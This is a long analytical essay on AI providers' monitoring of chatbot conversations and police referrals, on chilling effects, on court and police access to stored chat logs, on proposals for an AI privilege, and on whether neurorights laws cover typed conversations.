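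A hurried reviewer will refer more harmless users to the police and miss more dangerous ones. Flagged conversations are also the hardest to judge, because even the harmless users wrote something that a classifier marked as dangerous. Assuming that reviewers wrongly refer only 1% of these harmless users is optimistic, unless the company sets a very high bar for calling the police.

A high bar for acting on flagged accounts leads to the opposite mistake, missing real threats. OpenAI's reviewers saw the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but the company did not refer it to police. The woman suing OpenAI over her stalker alleges that the company restored his account after a human review, although its software had flagged it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that the flag was for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and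 that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chat logs naming people he was targeting.

### What happens after a referral

The clearest reported success is a case from August 2026. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system detected the plans, the company told the FBI, and police arrested him. As in *Tarasoff*, there was an identifiable victim. If the description is accurate, it is hard to see which of his rights could outweigh a warning.

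The example OpenAI chose is less clear. When it announced its third-quarter total, it linked to a report about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest in June, so he can't be one of the people OpenAI referred in the third quarter.

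His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Someone who types "yes, the barn" might be proposing a place for a murder or answering a question about where he keeps his tools. Anyone judging a user's intentions therefore needs both sides of the exchange, although sending both gives the police more of a private conversation.

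Cases like these cannot show how accurate referrals are, because they reach the news when police make an arrest, while mistaken referrals usually get no coverage.

Police have rarely commented on the quality of the reports they receive from AI providers. Threat assessment specialists, including some in law enforcement, told Mother Jones (2026) that high-risk cases involving chatbots are becoming more common, although only a few attacks have followed. This is evidence that the number of users planning attacks is not negligible, but the specialists were not assessing providers' referrals, and their work exposes them to the most alarming cases.

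For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed police officers and others who handle child-safety reports from online platforms. They found that officers received too many reports to investigate properly and struggled to tell which were urgent, partly because platforms often left out useful information. An AI provider that lowered its threshold for reporting possible violence could create the same problem.

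The police can also know things a reviewer does not. Mother Jones reports that local officers already knew of other worrying behaviour by the Tumbler Ridge shooter. An ambiguous message is much stronger evidence when the sender has a history of violence, because such people are more likely to be planning an attack. So a referral that is weak by itself may still be worth making if the police treat it as a reason to check their records, not as proof.

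### The arrest in Florida

The woman who threatened the Lee County Sheriff's Office in messages to Claude became national news in early October 2026. Her case is a good test of what counts as a correct alarm.

The 30-year-old woman did not resist arrest. Constantin reports that she was charged with a felony on 30 September, and that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison.

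The remaining details come largely from the arrest report, whose version of the messages appears in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, the woman allegedly wrote that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right then. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done, and that she had got a new gun that day.

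*Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) stresses that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the report's account of how it flagged and reviewed the messages. So outsiders do not know how much the reviewers read, what else she had written, or which policies Anthropic relied on. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, cites local television as saying that the company judged the threat credible. Dellinger supposes that it used its emergency exception. Both claims are plausible, but neither is Anthropic's own account. The word "diary" comes from the sheriff, who was repeating what she said after her arrest, when she had reason to play the messages down.

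Judging by the messages as reported, the referral looks like monitoring working as intended. A deputy can find out whether the new gun exists, which a reviewer has no way to do. Doing nothing because people often exaggerate late at night would have been reckless.

One could also fairly argue that Florida is punishing a woman for venting. She wrote that she would attack immediately, but almost 20 hours later she was at home typing to Claude again. She did not send the messages to the sheriff's office, so they could not frighten anyone there until Anthropic passed them on.

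The charge does not show which description is correct, because Florida's law punishes the threat itself and prosecutors do not have to prove that she was planning an attack. The police could count her conviction as a success even if she was like the 10,000 people in the worked example who were planning nothing. The statute applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a message to Claude may be a crime only because Anthropic has people read flagged conversations. A defence lawyer could argue that she did not know anyone would read her message.

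On present evidence, the referral was justified, but the felony charge is much harder to defend. Officers could have dealt with most of the danger by visiting her, talking to her and checking for weapons. The charge adds a possible prison sentence for words she apparently thought were private. It would be easier to defend if investigators showed that she had bought a gun and prepared to use it.

Sheriff Carmine Marceno defended the arrest by saying that when someone uses AI to make a threat, "we have to take that threat seriously." Many police forces would say the same. But if officers feel bound to act on whatever a provider sends them, the provider's reviewer in effect decides who gets a visit from armed deputies. In that case, Anthropic should hold its reviewers to a standard that fits that decision and tell users what it is.

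### Evidence that surveillance changes what people look up

Marceno also warned users that "you are never truly anonymous". People who take that seriously may avoid some subjects, even ones no classifier would have flagged, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Because the news broke suddenly, researchers could compare what people looked up before and after it.

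In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media. After the Snowden leaks in June 2013, views dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method of calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of articles on other subjects did not show the same change.

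This is a large effect on people reading an encyclopedia, which is legal and among the most innocent kinds of research. The main weakness is that Penney could not control what else happened in 2013. The Boston Marathon bombing in April probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks, so some of the later decline may have come from that interest fading. Penney also could not tell from page views why people stayed away.

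Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing the search would be if others found out. They then compared search volumes before and after June 2013 in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches for terms people thought risky fell relative to the others, by roughly two percentage points in an early version of the paper. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

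This design is more convincing than a before-and-after count because it compares risky and harmless terms over the same months. But the effect is much smaller than the one Penney found, and Google's public data give only a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches. The result for personally sensitive terms may be the most relevant to AI assistants, because it suggests that people who feel watched become more careful about private matters as well as subjects that might interest the police.

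Neither study separates good effects, such as stopping someone who is planning a bombing from reading about car bombs, from bad ones, such as deterring harmless readers. Attackers are so rare that they could account for almost none of a 20% fall in readers, so nearly all of those who stayed away must have been harmless.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to monitoring by providers. The leaks were about a government, which can put people in prison, and they led the news for months. Providers usually punish misuse with a ban, and they describe their monitoring in policies that few people read. People who don't know that anyone might read their conversations have no reason to censor them, so the effect on most users could currently be small.

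There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. A search is a few words long, while a conversation with an assistant can include a person's reasons, fears and half-formed plans, tied to an account. Referrals also weaken the distinction between the company and the state. After the Florida arrest, a user who fears the police has reason to be careful with Claude even if no government agency can access Anthropic's servers.

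Research on chatbot users has so far focused more on privacy in general than on misuse monitoring. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?*, interviewed 19 people about what they were willing to tell assistants such as ChatGPT. The users weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, and many misunderstood what happens to their data. The interviews help show how users think about this choice, but the sample is too small to estimate how many hold back. They also did not measure how a possible referral affects what users say.

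A study like Penney's could check whether people asked assistants fewer questions about violence, depression or illegal drugs after OpenAI's announcement of 30 October 2026 and after the news of the Florida arrest. Many users may have learned then that a conversation can lead to a visit from the police. Wikipedia and Google publish data on what people look up, but only the providers of assistants can count the subjects of private conversations. They could release weekly totals for broad subjects without exposing any individual user.

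Self-censorship could also make monitoring less accurate. Justice Clark worried in *Tarasoff* that dangerous patients would hide their thoughts from therapists. A careful attacker can just as easily stop confiding in an assistant or run a model at home. Someone who is only venting has less reason to think about the police and may carry on. If half the planners in the worked example left and everyone else stayed, reviewers would refer 36 planners and still about 10,000 other people, so the share of correct referrals would fall from 0.7% to about 0.4%.

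## Whether courts and police should be able to obtain stored conversations

Suppose the diarist loses his job a year after his bad evening and sues his employer for letting the manager humiliate him. The employer's lawyers ask for his conversations with the assistant. He deleted the page about making the manager bleed, but the provider kept a copy because a classifier had flagged it as a sign of possible danger to the manager. The lawyers want to use it instead to persuade a judge that the diarist was the menacing one.

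Logging raises a different question from monitoring. A reviewer may decide that the writer is venting and close the case, but the stored conversation remains available to anyone who later gets a court order for it, whatever the provider's reason for keeping it. In the second part of his study, Christakis observes that the memory and logging that make an assistant useful also make its records easy to search and demand. The law treats a conversation as an ordinary record, so users' privacy depends on what the provider retains and on their own habits.

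In a Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found 12 court cases that had cited chatbot logs over the previous two years. The number of cases involving such logs is probably higher, since police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect. One teenager, R.K.C., sued Meta and other companies, claiming that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement.

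### Strangers' conversations in a copyright suit

R.K.C. chose to sue, but most of the people whose conversations OpenAI had to produce for the New York Times were not involved in the newspaper's lawsuit.

The Times and its co-plaintiffs wanted to show that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word. In discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own account, at most 0.006% of the conversations (about 1,200) might support the claim. It offered to search for the relevant ones instead.

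District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he relied on three safeguards: the limited sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order already in force. The National Law Review reports that he also distinguished an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million.

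*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes OpenAI's argument that its users had "no stake in this case and no opportunity to defend their information". The complaint is fair, though OpenAI has its own reasons for resisting the order. Removing names also protects people less in conversations than in most data, because someone who has written for an hour about his marriage and his job may still be recognisable. But the lawyers are looking for copied articles, so the harm to any one user is probably small. The order could cover so many people only because OpenAI had stored so many conversations.

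### The Heppner and Warner rulings

Litigants who use an assistant to prepare their own cases may lose the secrecy that the law normally gives to such preparation. Two American judges considered this question on the same day, 10 February 2026, and reached opposite conclusions.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them.

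Heppner had claimed attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected that claim because Claude is not a lawyer. He added that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected conversations, trained on them and might disclose them to the authorities. The work-product doctrine covers material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff held that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it did not apply to reports that Heppner had written on his own initiative.

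Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to help with drafting. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes her reply that her opponents "cannot discover what I think". In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan agreed with her. He held that people who represent themselves can claim work-product protection, and that they lose it only if they disclose the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He found that Warner had done neither by using ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons".

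The rulings can be partly reconciled because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers. Even on Rakoff's view of the doctrine, Warner had a stronger case for protection than Heppner. But the judges disagree about whether typing something to an assistant counts as disclosing it to a third party.

Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that Rakoff misread existing law. The federal rules expressly protect documents prepared by a party as well as those prepared by a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege can also cover a client's exchange with someone who is not a lawyer, such as an interpreter, when the exchange is necessary for getting legal advice. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots, though they concede that Heppner might have failed it. They seem right that the work-product doctrine is not only for lawyers. But Rakoff has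 a good reply on the criminal rule, because it limits what a defendant must hand over in discovery, and agents had seized Heppner's documents under a warrant.

Neither ruling would help the diarist, who was not preparing a lawsuit when he wrote his page. Patti protected Warner's drafting because opponents should not be able to copy each other's preparation, and that reason does not cover all intimate material. His order even required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor.

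### What police need before they can read a conversation

Police often get conversations without asking the provider. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that most suspects agree when officers ask to look through their phones. Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars, agreed. Officers found that at about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

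If police seek stored conversations from the provider, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, may protect the user. The main obstacle is the third-party doctrine. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the classic statement of it from *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), that people have "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in information they voluntarily give to others. *Smith* concerned the phone numbers a man had dialled. Taken literally, the doctrine would remove constitutional protection from every conversation with an assistant, because the user has shared it with a company.

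The Supreme Court has since moved away from applying such rules literally to digital records. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. *Riley* involved a phone in a suspect's possession, so it limited the third-party doctrine only indirectly, by recognising how much of a person's life a phone can hold. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which limited the doctrine directly, the Court held that the government conducts a search when it collects as little as seven days of location records from a phone company, as *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) explains.

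In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court went further and ruled 6–3 that police had conducted a search by obtaining location data from Google, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Police had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time, to find a bank robber who had turned on Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

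Many people now routinely use AI assistants, and a year of conversations reveals much more about a person than a few hours of movements. It would be odd to protect location records but not those conversations. Still, the Court has not ruled on chatbots, and the government can argue that a user composes each message deliberately, while a phone reports its location in the background. Privacy protection may also depend on how an assistant is designed. Speakers at a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that users of AI agents and plug-ins may have a weaker claim to privacy because so many companies can see their data.

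In practice, federal investigators have been getting warrants. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes two, one served on OpenAI by Homeland Security Investigations and one served on xAI, the maker of Grok, by the FBI. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses conversations to the police, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to get. A defendant in *United States v. Kim* argued that his ChatGPT prompts were privileged, but in June 2026 a judge refused to block the warrant for them. Roth and Wexler explain that privilege does not stop the police from seizing material, though it may limit what they can read afterwards.

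A warrant for a named suspect's conversations is fairly easy to defend, because a judge must first find good grounds for it, as with a warrant to search a home. A reverse-prompt warrant, which would ask the provider to identify everybody who entered a given prompt, is far more troubling. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could probably comply with one, because the Homeland Security warrant relied on the company's ability to find an account from a particular prompt and reply. She notes that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until the company changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

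If somebody stabbed a manager in the diarist's city, the police could use a reverse-prompt warrant to ask for the names of every user who had recently described stabbing one. The diarist would be on the list because of a fantasy, before anyone had any other reason to suspect him. Courts should generally refuse such warrants and require the police to have a suspect first.

### Conversations released to the public

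On 3 December 2026, in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December. They will reach far more people than a police file would. The Canadian Press reports that the judge allowed only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice about making weapons. The logs on weapons and explosives will be withheld while the parties agree on how to file them under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor are a central issue in the case.

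OpenAI had asked Corley to seal everything. She answered that media reports had already made many of the conversations public and that the company had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for sealing and the province opposed it.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from disclosing users' messages. The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Meta Platforms v. DC* (2023) recounts that Congress passed the Act in 1986 because people had begun to keep private messages with companies instead of at home, where the police generally needed a warrant to get them. Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

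This is narrower than a ruling that the Act never covers chatbots, but it should worry users. Pfefferkorn argues that the Act does cover prompts and replies, because courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years. The Homeland Security warrant cites the Act, and she infers from this that the government agrees, though she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. If later courts decide that the Act does not apply, users will lose its warrant requirement and its limits on what providers may disclose voluntarily, and will have to depend on the Constitution and company policies.

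The release itself seems justified because, without the conversations, the families cannot easily show what ChatGPT contributed, and the public has a strong interest in knowing. It is uncomfortable, though, that the user is dead and the only party arguing for her privacy was the company whose conduct the logs may expose.

Freedom-of-information law can make conversations public even when there is no crime or lawsuit. In March 2025, New Scientist published conversations with ChatGPT by Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, which his department had released at the magazine's request. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The department had refused an earlier request that also covered his personal use. Limiting disclosure to official use is sensible, because the public has a claim to know how a minister does his job.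 But ministers who expect publication may stop asking the basic questions they most need to ask.

### Diaries, search histories and lawyers

A chat log resembles several older kinds of record, and each comparison suggests a different level of protection.

| Record | Who holds it | Can a court normally order its disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper diary | The writer | Yes, if it is relevant |
| Search history | The search company and often the user | Yes, if it is relevant |
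| Confidential legal advice | The client and the lawyer | No, with exceptions such as planning a crime |
| Chat log | The provider and often the user | Yes, unless it counts as preparation for a lawsuit |

American courts do not treat diaries as privileged, so comparing stored conversations to a diary, as users tend to prefer, offers less protection than they might expect. Courts protect diaries case by case, for example by blacking out passages. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal along with 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

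Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* describes Heppner's chats as "no more privileged than a Google search". That is right about current law, but a conversation reveals much more than a search. Price overstated this when he told the Post that with a chat log there is "no guessing at what your thought process is". A reader of the diarist's page would wrongly think he knew exactly what its writer intended. A chat log can mislead a jury more than a list of searches can, because it sounds so much like a confession.

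Treating AI providers like lawyers would give users the most protection, but it is the least accurate comparison. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets and can lose their licence for disclosing them, whereas an AI provider scans conversations for misuse, may train on them and can change its privacy policy.

### The case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, after the court in the New York Times suit stopped OpenAI from deleting chats (Ward 2025, *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?*). The argument for the privilege is that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because they need to speak freely, and people now take the same questions to AI.

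The best reason for a privilege is fairness to people who cannot afford a professional. Roth and Wexler describe public defenders in San Francisco so overloaded that they risked jail for contempt of court rather than accept new cases. A defendant who can afford a lawyer can ask in confidence whether to accept a plea bargain, but if a poor defendant asks Claude, the prosecutor may be able to use the question in court. However, this argument covers only some legal conversations, and existing law might already protect many of those. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes applying the work-product doctrine to people who represent themselves, which would not require a new privilege.

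Another argument appeals to dignity. Roth and Wexler cite a "humanistic" theory that privilege gives a person a private space with a trusted adviser. An assistant can provide something similar late at night, when human advisers are unavailable. But under this theory, privilege protects a relationship of trust, and users may be wrong to trust a provider that reserves the right to read and report their conversations.

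### The case against it

Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, objects first that an assistant is not bound by professional duties. Courts protect conversations with lawyers and therapists because these professionals owe duties of confidentiality and answer to a professional body. He compares an assistant to a calculator, which can do an accountant's sums, though no one proposes a legal privilege for calculators.

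He also says there is no evidence that people need a privilege to confide, since they already tell unprivileged services a great deal. This argument is less convincing because many users misunderstand who can see their conversations, so their openness today does not show how they would behave if they knew.

Secrecy would also benefit providers. Robbins warns that they could market a "confidential therapist" while withholding evidence of how it behaved from regulators and injured users. The privilege would presumably belong to the user, who could waive it only while alive. In American law, attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, so an AI privilege on the same model might have kept Van Rootselaar's conversations from the families of the people she killed, unless a court found an exception for planning a crime. The woman suing OpenAI over her stalker could face the same problem,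 because the privilege would belong to him.

A legal privilege for AI conversations would also conflict with misuse monitoring. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* observes that hiding chats from courts is hard to justify while the provider can examine them for training or advertising. A credible privilege might therefore require that providers be unable or forbidden to read protected conversations. OpenAI would then have to give up much of its monitoring or persuade lawmakers to allow an exception for it.

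Robbins would prefer confidentiality laws for sensitive uses such as mental-health support. These laws would limit how long providers keep conversations and how else they use them, and would let a judge supervise disclosure in emergencies.

### Whether cognitive liberty supports a privilege

Cognitive liberty seems at first to support a privilege better than it supports ordinary confidentiality. A court order overrides a provider's promise of confidentiality, and the state would use such an order to force disclosure of the diarist's thinking. A privilege would prevent that. Cognitive liberty would also justify a privilege better than Altman's comparison with lawyers does, because the claim that people need freedom to think does not depend on whether an assistant has professional duties.

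But the argument supports a different privilege from the one Altman proposes. If the diarist's page deserves a privilege because he was thinking when he wrote it, the same page in a paper notebook deserves one too. Robbins calls it incongruous to protect words typed into software more than identical words written by hand, and a defender of cognitive liberty ought to agree. A consistent privilege would cover all private reflective writing, including Winston Smith's diary and the OpenAI president's journal. It would not cover much of what people ask assistants to do, such as drafting a contract or finding a victim's address.

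Even that privilege would only partly protect mental privacy. It would keep the page out of evidence but would not stop an employee from reading it, a company from training on it or a thief from stealing it. Confidentiality rules with short retention periods would reduce all of those risks, and a court cannot order a provider to produce a page it has deleted. For most users, who will never be in a lawsuit, these rules matter more than the privilege.

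Cognitive liberty therefore gives good reason to restrict access to stored conversations, but not to forbid it. The police should need a warrant for a particular suspect, and civil litigants should have to show that a conversation is relevant to the case and that they cannot get the evidence elsewhere. In the diarist's lawsuit, a judge could read the page privately before the employer's lawyers saw it. If the diarist claimed that the manager had ruined his peace of mind, a few lines about his anger might be relevant. The description of the bleeding would probably reveal very little about how his manager had treated him, so the judge could withhold it.

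## Whether neurorights laws cover typed conversations

Courts have mostly treated stored conversations as ordinary records. Neurorights, the proposed or enacted rights protecting the brain and mind, appear to offer stronger protection for private thoughts that people write down, and several legislatures have adopted them in some form. But their drafters were mainly thinking about machines that record the brain, so most of the definitions depend on where information comes from rather than how much it reveals.

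In 2017, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed human rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (roughly, remaining the same person). *Brain Data in Context* (Susser and Cabrera, 2023) explains that Ienca and Andorno's right to mental privacy would cover any information about a person's brain that a "neurodevice" had recorded. Also in 2017, a group led by Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, wrote in the journal *Nature* that citizens should have a right "to keep their neural data private".

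Neither version of mental privacy covers the diarist's page, because no device recorded his brain activity. The right to cognitive liberty might have covered more, but legislators have mostly taken up the parts about neural data.

### Chile's constitution and the headset case

Chile acted first, amending Article 19 of its constitution in 2021. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, summarises the amendment as directing lawmakers to safeguard especially "brain activity and information originating from it". Read literally, that phrase covers all writing, including diaries and shopping lists, because writing originates in brain activity. Mexico's Charter of Digital Rights can be read the same way, since it protects data obtained "directly or indirectly" through patterns of neural activity.

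It seems unlikely that anyone intended the category to include all writing, because a category that broad would not set anything apart for special care. Horiuchi reads the Chilean amendment as focused on the brain as a source of information. The amendment also mainly guides later legislation and does not set out what a company must do with a user's data.

In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the data it had collected on a former senator with a headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) describes the deletion as a direct consequence of the new protections. The diarist would like the flagged copy of his page deleted too. But EEG recordings are brain data under any definition, so the case gives little guidance on whether the amendment covers anything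 else.

### Neural data in American state law

Five American states have passed laws on neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it.

Most of these laws add neural data to the "sensitive" information that an existing privacy statute protects. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that Vermont's law requires companies to get consent, limit what they use the data for, and carry out assessments. So even if the diarist's page counted as neural data, he would gain a consumer's rights over it, which are far weaker than the near-absolute protection some philosophers want for thought.

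*The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the wording of the four earlier states' laws. The last column shows how each definition applies to the diarist's page.

| State | What the law covers | Main limit | The typed page |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" | Excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information" | Outside |
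| Colorado | Information from "the measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" | Only if someone uses it, or means to, for identification | Almost certainly outside |
| Connecticut | Information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" | Leaves out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord | Almost certainly outside |
| Montana | Information from measuring the nervous system, or that neurotechnology captures | Excludes "downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as movement | Outside |

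Victory points out that typing literally involves neural data, because the brain sends signals through the nerves to the hands. Someone could argue that a keyboard measures the last step of that process. But a law that treated all typing as sensitive neural data could be unworkable, which is why lawmakers added exclusions. Even if the argument succeeded in Colorado, it would apply better to the rhythm of the diarist's typing, which can help identify him, than to the meaning of his words.

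The exclusions also leave out much brain data. Colorado's law covers neural data only when it is used to identify people, a restriction that Magee and colleagues attribute to lobbying. Companies rarely use neural data that way, so the law may apply to very little of it. Montana added its rules to a genetic privacy act without changing the act's definition of the organisations it covers, so the rules may not apply to headset makers that do no genetic work.

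California's privacy law separately treats the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive, unless the business is the intended recipient. A provider can argue that it is the intended recipient of messages typed to its assistant, so this provision may not protect the diarist.

### UNESCO's broader wording

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is the text most likely to cover the page. The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted it in November 2025. According to a UNESCO brochure, it covers neural data and also "non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states". The brochure's examples are all bodily: eye tracking, variation in heart rate, and how well the skin conducts electricity. But a page about wanting to see a man bleed is much better evidence of its author's state of mind than skin conductance is, so it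 falls within the ordinary meaning of the quoted phrase.

Being covered by UNESCO's Recommendation would not help the diarist much. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding, although it could become persuasive authority when regulators enforce existing privacy law. It also recommends that companies collect or share such data only with the person's explicit agreement or on a legal basis, so a government could authorise misuse monitoring by statute without going against it.

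### Why a brain signal may get more protection than a confession

Suppose the diarist wore a meditation headband while he typed, and its recording might suggest that he was tense. California would treat the recording as sensitive information, with stricter rules if the headband's maker used it to infer something about him. The same provision would not cover the page he typed, which names the man he is angry with and describes what he imagines doing to him. Neural data law would also not protect a confession to a burglary on the next page.

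European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. Horiuchi reports that the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to the analysis of biometric data, such as a voice or a face, not written text. An employer could therefore break the rule by using software to detect the diarist's anger in his voice, but not by using it to detect anger in his messages to a workplace assistant.

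Brain recordings reveal less than this difference in treatment suggests. Susser and Cabrera stress that neural signals reveal little about a person's mental life until someone combines them with other measurements. Inferences from text can be weak too. Horiuchi cites a study in which two OpenAI models estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with those people's questionnaire answers. However, text can also state private information directly, as in a confession, and then no inference is needed.

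There are decent reasons to treat neural data differently. The diarist chose his words but not his brain waves, and he can't know what the recording will reveal in ten years, when decoding may have improved. Some devices that collect neural data are also implanted inside the skull. These reasons justify giving brain recordings more protection than their present contents warrant, but they don't justify ignoring a written page that already reveals more.

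### Cognitive biometrics

Magee, Ienca and Farahany agree that neural data is too narrow a category. They propose "cognitive biometric data" instead, which covers neural data and "other biometric and biosensor data" that could "be processed and used to infer mental states". A biosensor is a device that monitors the body, such as a heart-rate monitor in a watch. Farahany and Ienca served on the expert group that wrote UNESCO's first draft, which contained a version of this definition.

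The proposal responds to companies' current practices. Magee and colleagues examined the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual-reality headsets and fitness wearables. All the makers of brain interfaces and fitness wearables said they collected such data in at least some circumstances. Only Apple stated explicitly that it encrypts biometric data so that its own employees cannot see it. The proposed rules would require informed consent, limits on how much data companies collect and why, rights to correct and delete it, and strong security.

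Magee and colleagues count desires and intentions as mental states, so a misuse classifier used to judge whether the diarist means to hurt his manager is inferring a mental state. But it falls outside the category because it works from his typed words, and a keyboard is not a biosensor in any normal sense. If he had dictated the page, the category might cover software that judged his intentions from the tremor in his voice, but it would not cover software that used a transcript.

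Other scholars use "mental data", in a different sense from Palermos's, for any data from which someone could infer a person's mental states. Magee and colleagues prefer a narrower category that requires a bodily source, because it gives regulators a clearer standard. That is an advantage, since almost anything people write supports some guess about their minds. But the category excludes the diarist's page because of its source, however private the page is.

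### Rules triggered by the inference

Horiuchi starts from the conclusion that someone draws, whatever data it came from. The proposed rules apply when three conditions hold together:

- Technology produces or shapes a score, label, alert or other representation.
- Someone presents or uses it as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides.
- It is linked to an identifiable person.

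An employer who rejects an applicant because software labelled her emotionally unstable has harmed her even if the label is wrong. Horiuchi would let her challenge the label without conceding that it revealed anything real about her mind. The same duties would apply whether the label came from a headset or from her old posts.

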